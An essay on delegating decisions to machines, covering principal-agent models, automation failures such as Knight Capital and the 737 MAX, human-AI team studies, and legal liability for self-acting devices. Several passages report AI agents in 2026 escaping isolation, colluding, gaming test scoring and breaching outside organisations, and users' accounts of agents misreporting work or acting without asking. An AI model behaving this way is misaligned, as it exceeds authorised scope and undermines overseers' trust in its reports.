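Wiener asked users to be quite sure that the machine's goal matched their own. Economists who study how managers delegate to subordinates have asked how much mismatch a manager should accept. In 1977, Bengt Holmström introduced the problem, in which someone in authority relies on an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different.

Suppose the greenhouse owner must decide what share of a tank of fuel to burn tonight. The right share, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The system can work out x from its instruments, but the owner cannot. The system's designers cared more about plants than about fuel bills, so it aims for x + b. A spare can covers the nights when that is more than the tank holds. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between the share burned and x, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

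An owner who has to guess does best to burn half the tank, and loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. An owner who hands over the decision always gets an error of b and loses b², so handing it over is better when b is below about 0.29. If b is 0.1, the loss is 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from guessing. If b is 0.3, the loss is 0.09, slightly more than the loss from guessing.

The owner could also keep the decision and ask the system for a report. If the system chooses its report to get its way, it will exaggerate the cold, and an owner who knows this will discount what it reports. Only a rough message survives. With b at 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "mild" when x is below 0.3 and "cold" when it is above. The owner burns 0.15 of the tank after the first message and 0.65 after the second. The system has no reason to lie, because at x = 0.3 it wants to burn 0.4,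 which is exactly halfway between the two. The average loss is

(0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.031

which is better than guessing but three times as bad as letting the biased system decide. With b at 0.3, the owner cannot believe any message and is back to guessing.

| Arrangement | Average loss, b = 0.1 | Average loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner guesses | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Owner acts on the biased report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
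| System decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| System decides, up to a limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Owner acts on an honest report | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row comes from Holmström, who proved that in a setting like this one the delegator does best to let the agent choose freely within a range. Here the best range has an upper limit of 1 − b, so with b at 0.3 the system may burn up to 0.7 of the tank. On nights when x is below 0.4, it burns 0.3 too much, as before. On colder nights it burns exactly 0.7, which is the best guess because it is midway between 0.4 and 1. The loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.054. A system too biased to choose freely is therefore still worth using under a limit, such as the owner's £50 cap on fuel.

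How much bias a delegator should accept also depends on how uncertain the delegator is. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), by the economist Wouter Dessein, shows that a delegator should hand over control rather than ask for reports as long as the bias is not too large relative to the delegator's uncertainty. In the greenhouse, suppose the nights are so alike that x always lies between 0.35 and 0.65. The loss from burning half the tank is then only 0.3² ÷ 12 = 0.0075, which is less than the 0.01 loss from the better-informed system, so the owner should buy a timer.

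Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto typically makes the delegator worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This conflicts with the common advice to let a machine propose and a person approve. The veto probably hurts because subordinates who expect it propose whatever will get past it, which hides part of what they know. The result therefore applies to delegates that can anticipate the veto and gain by evading it. A thermostat can't do either, so the finding is no reason to give up its off switch.

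Small mismatches can also add up. Tomašev and colleagues worry about chains in which one agent passes a task to a second and the second to a third, each carrying out any request that breaks no explicit rule. If each of three links adds a mismatch of 0.1 in the same direction, the total is 0.3. Because the loss is the square of the mismatch, it is 0.09, nine times the loss from a single link. Mismatches in different directions would partly cancel out.

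### Honest advice to someone who can act

Delegation cannot do better than the bottom row of the table, where the loss is zero if the system reports x truthfully and the owner is awake, understands the report and can reach the valve. All the loss from advice in the second row arises because the adviser shapes its report to influence the decision. A fuel gauge cannot do this, though human subordinates often do. Karnofsky's case for tool AI is essentially that far more capable programs can also report without trying to influence the decision. Yudkowsky replied that this gets difficult once the reasoning is too long to display.

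In this model, then, the case for delegation rests on absence, delay, incapacity or advice that the delegator can't trust. The same numbers indicate how much of these it takes. Suppose an honest report reaches the owner in time with probability r, and the heater otherwise burns a preset half tank. The average loss is

(1 − r) ÷ 12

A self-acting system with b at 0.1 does better than this once the owner misses more than 12 percent of the reports, and with b at 0.2 the threshold is 48 percent. An owner who sleeps through one frost in three should therefore accept the first system and refuse the second. Incapacity has a similar effect. If the owner gets every report but always sets the valve 0.15 too high or too low, the loss is 0.0225, and the system with b at 0.1 is again the better choice.

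The model overstates the value of advice because it leaves out the effort of reading a report and acting on it. Maes would have objected that people have hundreds of such reports to read. If we count the owner's effort as a loss of 0.02 a night, the system with b at 0.1 does better than advice even when the owner is at home and perfectly competent.

It also makes delegation look better than it is, because it assumes that the owner knows b and that b is the same every night. In Wiener's bottle factory, the mismatch was zero until the orders stopped, and then it was enormous. An owner who has watched a system burn slightly too much fuel on a hundred ordinary nights can estimate b well for those nights, but has learned very little about what the system will do when a pane breaks.

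### Instructions with gaps

Writing instructions for the broken pane and every other situation that might arise would take too long. Suppose that 20 facts might matter on a given night, each of them true or false, such as whether the price of fuel has doubled. They can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. An owner who spent one minute on each combination, for eight hours a day, would finish in about six years, and the instructions would still cover only the facts that the owner had thought of. Grouping similar cases shortens the work enormously, but the owner could be wrong that the differences within a group won't matter.

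*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compares the goal that designers give a machine to a contract between an employer and a worker. No real contract states what to do in every circumstance, because nobody can foresee every circumstance or describe it precisely enough for a court to check. Contracts work anyway because law and custom supply the missing terms. The paper gives the example of a robot whose designers reward it for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward does not account for vases. A human worker would walk around the vase without being told, knowing that the employer would object to the breakage and that a court might well agree.

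Designers need to give machines some way to work out what a community would take an instruction to imply, because a longer list of instructions will not be enough. A gardener told to save the crop doesn't steal the neighbour's fuel, even though the owner never mentioned it, but a machine that takes the order literally has no reason not to.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a different way to deal with the gaps. Wright and Sparks (2023) explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that he calls the trouble with fixed objectives the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell wants machines to pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain about what those objectives are. They would then have an incentive to ask for guidance and to let people switch them off.

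A system that is unsure what its owner wants has an incentive to let the owner cancel its decisions. Suppose it estimates a 70 percent chance that the owner would welcome a large order of fuel, which would be worth 4, and a 30 percent chance that the owner would regret it, which would be worth −6. If it places the order without allowing a veto, the expected value is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If it lets the owner cancel, the bad orders never go through, and the expected value is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Unlike Dessein's subordinate, the system has no separate goal to protect, so a veto can only help. But if the system were certain that the owner wanted the fuel, it would expect 4 either way and would have no incentive to allow a veto, even if it was wrong. The benefit also disappears if the owner is unable to cancel, for example while under anaesthetic, and the uncertain system's expected value is then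 1 again.

Wright and Sparks think Russell should have gone further. People sometimes want things that are pointless or bad, and they think a machine that serves those wants efficiently is not really intelligent. They would like machines to respond to reasons for and against the goals themselves, which most people have not considered when they give a machine a task. Such a machine might protect owners from their own foolish instructions, but it could also act like Falcone and Castelfranchi's gardener, who let the crop freeze to protect the owner's savings.

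Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, focus less on a machine's goal than on its means. A caregiver robot with the good goal of preparing dinner might put its owner's cat in the microwave. They argue that an agent acts autonomously only if it has coherent reasons, and that coherence rules out much wrongdoing. Its reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way, and it must not interfere with other people's plans. On this view, a robot may pull its owner out of the path of an unseen car, because the owner meant to cross only if no car was coming, but it may not lock the owner in a closet to prevent a false tax return, because that would also prevent many innocent actions.

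Rules like these would keep the greenhouse system away from the neighbour's fuel, but they would not determine whether half a crop is enough, which depends on what the particular owner cares about. Hooker and Kim also do not claim that anyone can build such a machine yet.

All these proposals for filling the gaps make the machine harder to predict. Whether it relies on custom, guesses about the owner's wishes or ethical principles, it has to judge how they apply to each case, and the owner won't know that judgement beforehand. A thermostat's behaviour can be described in two lines, but a system that can use any three of six remedies, in any order, has 120 possible plans. The owner might understand every plan and still not know which to expect. Wright and Sparks accept that nobody can completely foresee what an autonomous agent will do. The ability that lets a machine save the crop when a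 pane breaks would also let it act on a misunderstanding in ways nobody had thought to forbid, so a good match between its goal and the owner's matters more as machines get better at filling gaps.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A machine needs no judgement to fit Wiener's description. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in a program that sent share orders to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the causes.

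The program took each customer's order and sent out smaller orders until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old part of the code, called Power Peg, had once done this, using a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 moved the counter elsewhere without testing the old code again. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once started Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

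In 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight traded 397 million shares that its customers had not asked for and lost over $10 million a minute.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. In the hour and a half before the open, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as warnings and people generally did not read them. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Much like Wiener's patient with ataxia, they had the power to act but lacked the information they needed, in this case about what to stop.

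Knight had set a limit of $2 million on that account, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The program built up positions of about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, it would have hit a working limit in less than a second. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those coming in. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to limit such risks.

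Samuel could fairly have said this case supported him, since everything the program did came from what people had put into it, and his reply made an exception for malfunctions anyway. Wiener could have said the same, because the explanation came only after the money was lost. In the economists' terms, b, the gap between the two goals, was zero, since Knight wanted to fill its customers' orders and nobody had given the program a different goal. A better match between goals would not have saved the firm any money, but a simple limit that worked at the program's speed would have saved most of it.

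### AI agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Knight's program could only repeat one kind of action. An AI agent that chooses how to pursue its goal may also find a way around a limit, and several did so in 2026.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. METR investigated and found that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and attacked together. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations because of badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after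 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like what Tomašev and colleagues call reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and METR's finding can be explained without one. A high score was a good sign of hacking skill as long as the agents could raise it only by solving the problems. In 1960, Wiener described a military version, in which a machine trained on war games wins on points but sacrifices the country.

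These incidents are better evidence that such behaviour can happen than of how often it does. Most came from hacking tests, where developers want an agent to search for weaknesses, so they provide little evidence of how an agent that books train tickets would behave.

For simpler machines, Knight's loss is the more relevant warning. A thermostat takes one reading and has two possible actions, and it cannot look for a third. The same is more or less true of the automatic pull-up in an F-16 and the insulin pump. These machines can keep applying a rule wrongly until something stops them, but they cannot invent a way to satisfy it. The agents' behaviour in 2026 is therefore no reason to distrust a thermostat.

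It does affect how an owner should set limits on a more capable system. The £50 cap on fuel could be a written instruction or a prepaid card with £50 on it. An agent searching for ways to save the crop may treat the instruction as one consideration among several, but to overspend on the card it would have to find money elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had got past barriers meant to isolate them, so the owner should also make sure the system cannot top up the card.

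## Whether a supervising person improves the result

A greenhouse system with a £50 card can't spend more than that, but it can still spend the money badly. To catch such mistakes, the owner needs somebody to check its work or take over from it. People who keep to simple tools put a person at every step, while those who adjust the degree of delegation call one in when the stakes rise or the machine runs into trouble. Both approaches assume that the person improves the result. This is often true, but in some plants, cockpits and experiments the supervisor has not helped or has made things worse, and a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise.

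### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that a designer of an industrial plant who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of hard tasks. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

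A supervisor takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more manual skill than usual. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control the plant like a beginner. The resulting swings make it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator has misjudged a correction.

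Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time for this. Bainbridge also feared that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to learn.

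Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for a person to judge whether a machine's decisions are acceptable if a company installed the machine because human judgement was not good enough.

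She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies. If a process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She wrote that the plant should not be built if a failure would be unacceptable and the automatic response cannot be made reliable. The most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

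The neighbour with the greenhouse key is in the same position. If the thermostat works for ten winters and fails on the coldest night of the eleventh, the neighbour will have to light the stove in the dark without having lit it in ten years.

### Norman's reply

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, agreed that crews lose track of what automatic equipment is doing, but disagreed about the cause. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), he blamed poor feedback to the people supervising it. In 1985, for example, an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot countered the aircraft's tendency to turn until it reached the limit of its control. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

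Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would have delegated just as much, but the first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the crew would have looked for the reason.

People can evidently lose track of a human partner too, as in an accident he described that involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated. The captain rarely answered the first officer's calls anyway, so his silence did not seem strange. United Airlines had studied this problem in a simulator by having captains pretend to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise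 the problem and correct it.

Norman concluded that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent. Automation in between can take over the work but cannot handle every abnormality or report its own difficulties. More alarms would not help much, because crews already had too many unreliable ones. On the 747, the autopilot turned the control wheel in plain view, but nobody remarked on it. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that keeps people informed as naturally as a colleague does.

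His explanation fits the 747 case well, and Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. But feedback does not replace practice. A captain who hears every remark from the first officer knows what the aircraft is doing but is still not flying it. Norman's reply therefore addresses the loss of attention better than the loss of skill.

In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors learn to expect it to work. A supervisor also needs time to respond. Norman pointed out that an airline crew in trouble may have minutes, while a driver might have one second.

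### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a self-acting device, much simpler than an autopilot, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read far too high. The automatic flight-control system MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS also responded to a false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

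The pilots were trained and at the controls, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. It had assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds and use an existing procedure to cut power to the motor that MCAS was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without simulating the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. The real crews had to find the cause while also dealing with those warnings.

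The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew saved the same aircraft from the same fault by cutting the power to the motor, and landed safely. They had a third pilot in the cockpit to help watch what was happening. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was going too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

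MCAS acted on readings from a faulty sensor and worked against pilots who could see that something was wrong. Boeing had relied on pilots to counter MCAS without telling them it existed. Better feedback would have helped, as Norman would expect, but Boeing also had to limit what MCAS could do. The redesigned version compares both sensors, acts only once each time they indicate too steep an angle, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back. The F-16's automatic pull-up had such restrictions from the start.

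### What happens when the machine fails

Accidents show how supervision can go wrong, but not how often. Experimenters can compare people who use different degrees of automation, and then make the automation fail. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis that pooled 18 such experiments. It ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between those ranks and people's results.

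| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people generally did better and had less to do while the machine worked, but they did worse when they had to take over. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. They found no intermediate degree of automation that kept the benefits without making people worse at taking over.

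The effect was strongest in six experiments comparing machines that only collect and analyse information with machines that also choose the action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. One explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. These results support the tool view, since a person's ability to take over seems to suffer most when the machine also chooses the action.

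Only nine of the 18 experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on nine at most. Nearly all the participants were students or other beginners at the task. Jamieson and Skraaning distrust such predictions for complex systems and argue that complex technologies differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a power station.

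### When people overrule a better machine

Many supervisors only decide whether to accept the machine's answer and never have to take over. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

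On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

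| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If we treat the machine's answer as the starting point, then

accuracy together = machine's accuracy + mistakes corrected − right answers spoiled

People supervising a machine introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they introduced per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

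The same sum shows why a good machine is hard to improve on. Suppose that the machine is right a share a of the time, and that the supervisor corrects a share q of its mistakes but spoils a share w of its right answers. Supervision raises accuracy only if

q × (1 − a) > w × a

If a machine is right 73 percent of the time, a supervisor who corrects 60 percent of its mistakes can spoil up to 22 percent of its right answers without making the overall result worse. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the limit falls to 0.6 percent. But this calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. A supervisor who stops one ruinous payment may be worth having even after wrongly delaying dozens of good ones.

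The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that they came before the leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. A larger replication by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and pools 420 papers, almost none of them from the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35, so newer AI has not eliminated the problem. That shortfall is based on the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone.

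A weakness of this replication is that AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so it may contain little evidence about the newest models.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, but it suggests that giving a person the final say on every answer is a poor default. More than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked this way, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance.

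The average loss does not occur in every case. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock decisions after seeing recommendations from a language model that had access to a conventional stock-control method. Averaged over three test cases, they scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives: a person with the conventional method, and the language model working alone.

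### Whether supervisors lose their skill

Colonoscopy may be a modern example of the fading skill Bainbridge warned about. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, using such a system raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

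In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after.

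The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have grown used to the screen directing their attention, which would be closer to a lapse in watching than to a loss of skill, but the study cannot distinguish the two.

The study by Budzyń and colleagues also cannot establish that AI caused the drop, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the association remained after adjustment for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or other trends over time might explain the result, and found no other direct study of the question. *Bridging the Precancerous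 Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, cites a prospective trial in which doctors neither gained nor lost skill. The evidence so far justifies continuing to measure how doctors perform without AI, but is too thin to justify taking AI away from them.

### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents often depend on the agent's own reports of what it has done, whereas an operator in one of Bainbridge's plants could at least read the gauges. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of an agent that had not carried out a task as its user expected.

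| Complaint | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Kept running without getting anywhere | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported doing something it had not done | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These shares reflect what people chose to post, so they are not failure rates. In the same study, 73 experienced users rated short accounts of such failures. They considered the more serious kinds harder to notice, which weakens the case for supervision. People easily notice when an agent flatters them, but may never find out that it got around a security control. Users who had already experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than other users did, so experience may help.

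One Reddit user complained that having to watch most of an agent's actions took several times longer than doing the job alone. Bainbridge reported a similar result from 1980, in which performance was worse with computer help because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

A person can also object to what an agent did even when the work was good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send e-mail. In one task, the agent e-mailed a professor without showing the student the message first. Most students thought the e-mail was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. One student had told the agent to send the e-mail and still expected to see it first.

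Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the e-mail and 2.40 for checking which assignment file to hand in, although a mistake with the file could have harmed them more. The agent only gave its opinion on the file, and the student still had to submit it, but nobody could take back the e-mail. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the study cannot isolate the reason.

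These students were much keener on approval than the people in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, who were judging imaginary services and seldom mentioned a right to review. The students had just seen a real message go out under their names, and people may not think to ask for a preview until they have gone without one.

People may want to approve an action and still not read the request carefully. Neither study of AI agents measured how closely people read approval requests, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Staff at Knight Capital generally did not read the e-mails that could have warned them, and the operators Bainbridge described could fill in a log without taking in the numbers.

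An agent that asks for approval 200 times a day, at 30 seconds a request, takes up an hour and 40 minutes of a person's time. If one request in 200 is a mistake, the person will approve 199 good ones for every bad one and has little reason to keep checking. An agent that asks only before sending, paying for or deleting something might ask five times a day, which is few enough for the person to read every request.

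### Matching the supervision to the task

Supervision helps most when the person knows something the machine does not and has time to use it. NASA's engineers improved the AI-planned route on Mars because they had ground-level pictures that the model lacked. The student knows what the professor already knows, and the greenhouse owner knows whether the glazier is coming tomorrow. In such cases it makes sense to require approval before any irreversible step.

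Supervision tends to make the result worse when a person has the final say on each case in a task the machine does better, as with the hotel reviews. The person's time is better spent on the parts the machine does badly, or on checking a sample of results to see whether the machine still does better. Someone who has to step in when the machine fails also needs regular practice, even if the work is slightly worse on practice days. For example, the greenhouse neighbour could run the stove one evening each autumn.

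A manager can test whether approval is working by planting a few mistakes in the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. The manager should tell the reviewer afterward which mistakes were planted, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

A supervising person can add almost no protection against failures that are both rare and fast. A driver who has watched a car steer itself for a thousand hours may have one second to notice a fault and correct it. The protection has to come from the machine or from limits on where people may use it. A company may still put a person in the seat, but that person will mostly just take the blame when the car fails.

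## Responsibility and conduct when a machine acts for someone

People blame the driver partly because they want somebody to answer for the harm, and a car can't. Supporters of tools fear that self-acting machines let owners do at a distance what they would be ashamed, or forbidden by law, to do by hand. Supporters of delegation reply that the same rules still bind the owner, who may even choose better when deciding in advance. Courts faced the legal question long before computers, because people guarded empty buildings and vineyards with guns that fired by themselves.

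### A gun in an empty house

Edward and Bertha Briney owned an unoccupied farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. They boarded up the windows and put up signs. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed, pointed it at the bedroom door and ran a wire from the doorknob to the trigger. Edward Briney first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at his wife's suggestion. Five weeks later, Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, entered the house to take old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and destroyed part of his shin bone.

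Katko pleaded guilty to theft, and a court fined him $50. A jury nevertheless awarded him $20,000 for his injuries and another $10,000 to punish the Brineys, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The court relied on a rule from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs, that an owner may not do "indirectly and by a mechanical device" what he could not lawfully do in person. If Edward Briney had been in the room, he could have used reasonable force to make Katko leave, but he could not have shot him to protect some jars. He could have used a gun only against someone who endangered a human life or was committing a violent felony. The Brineys set the gun because they were away, but this made it harder to justify, since Katko threatened nobody in an empty house.

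The rule also creates a problem for owners whose devices can't tell visitors apart. A man on the bed could have seen who was at the door, while the gun responded to any movement of the doorknob. The court cited one case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop, and another in which a gun killed a boy at a chili stand. An owner can be sure of staying within the law only if the owner could lawfully have done the same thing in person in every situation that sets off the device.

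A guard robot that recognised policemen and children would make fewer terrible mistakes, but its owner still could not have it shoot a thief over fruit jars. Meyerowitz (2019) discussed the case in relation to such robots in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*.

One judge, Justice Larson, dissented. The Brineys had testified that they only wanted to frighten intruders, and he thought the jury should have had to decide whether they meant to shoot anyone. If they did not, he would have held them liable only for negligence. His point carries more weight for machines that are not weapons. If a greenhouse heater burns down a neighbour's shed, the owner did not intend the fire, so a court would normally ask whether the owner had been careless. Iowa's legislators later made the owner's intention matter less for spring guns. Under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and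 traps* (2017), it is a crime to set a gun or trap that is meant to be sprung by a person and can cause serious injury, even if nobody ever springs it.

### Mines and who sets them off

Under the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, the legality of some weapons depends on whether they are used as tools or as self-acting machines. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which the treaty defines as mines designed to explode when a person is present, comes near or touches them. A mine that a soldier sets off with a switch falls outside that definition, even if it contains the same explosive. For example, an army bound by the treaty may fire a Claymore mine by hand but may not attach a tripwire to it.

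The soldier with the switch can wait for a shepherd to pass, but a tripwire can't, and it may still be there years after the war. The treaty is therefore stricter than the rule in Iowa. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier in person, but may not leave an anti-personnel mine to do it. The treaty does not forbid all unattended weapons, however. It leaves out mines designed to explode under vehicles, which are also set off by their victims.

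Five countries that border Russia have left the treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Their governments said that the military threat had grown since Russia, which never joined the treaty, invaded Ukraine. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while at war, because the treaty delays any withdrawal until the fighting ends. Instead, it announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in.

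The military case for leaving is largely that soldiers cannot be everywhere. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 km long. If one soldier with a switch could watch half a kilometre, and soldiers worked in three shifts, watching the whole border would take about 8,000 of them. Cameras and remote switches would reduce the number as long as the connection held. The withdrawals reflect a new judgement about how badly these countries need mines, and are not evidence that victim-activated mines have become better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

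### Answering for what a program does

A greenhouse system is more likely to waste its owner's money than to injure anyone. Suppose it orders 1,000 litres of fuel from a supplier's program when 100 would have been enough. In the United States, the owner generally can't refuse to pay just because no person read the order.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review. Under the act, two such agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

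The model law protects people from some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program. A buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering fuel on a supplier's automated website may be able to cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the error and the buyer reports it promptly, returns the fuel and has not benefited from it. This protection does not cover errors made by the buyer's own program. For those, the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake, which may not help.

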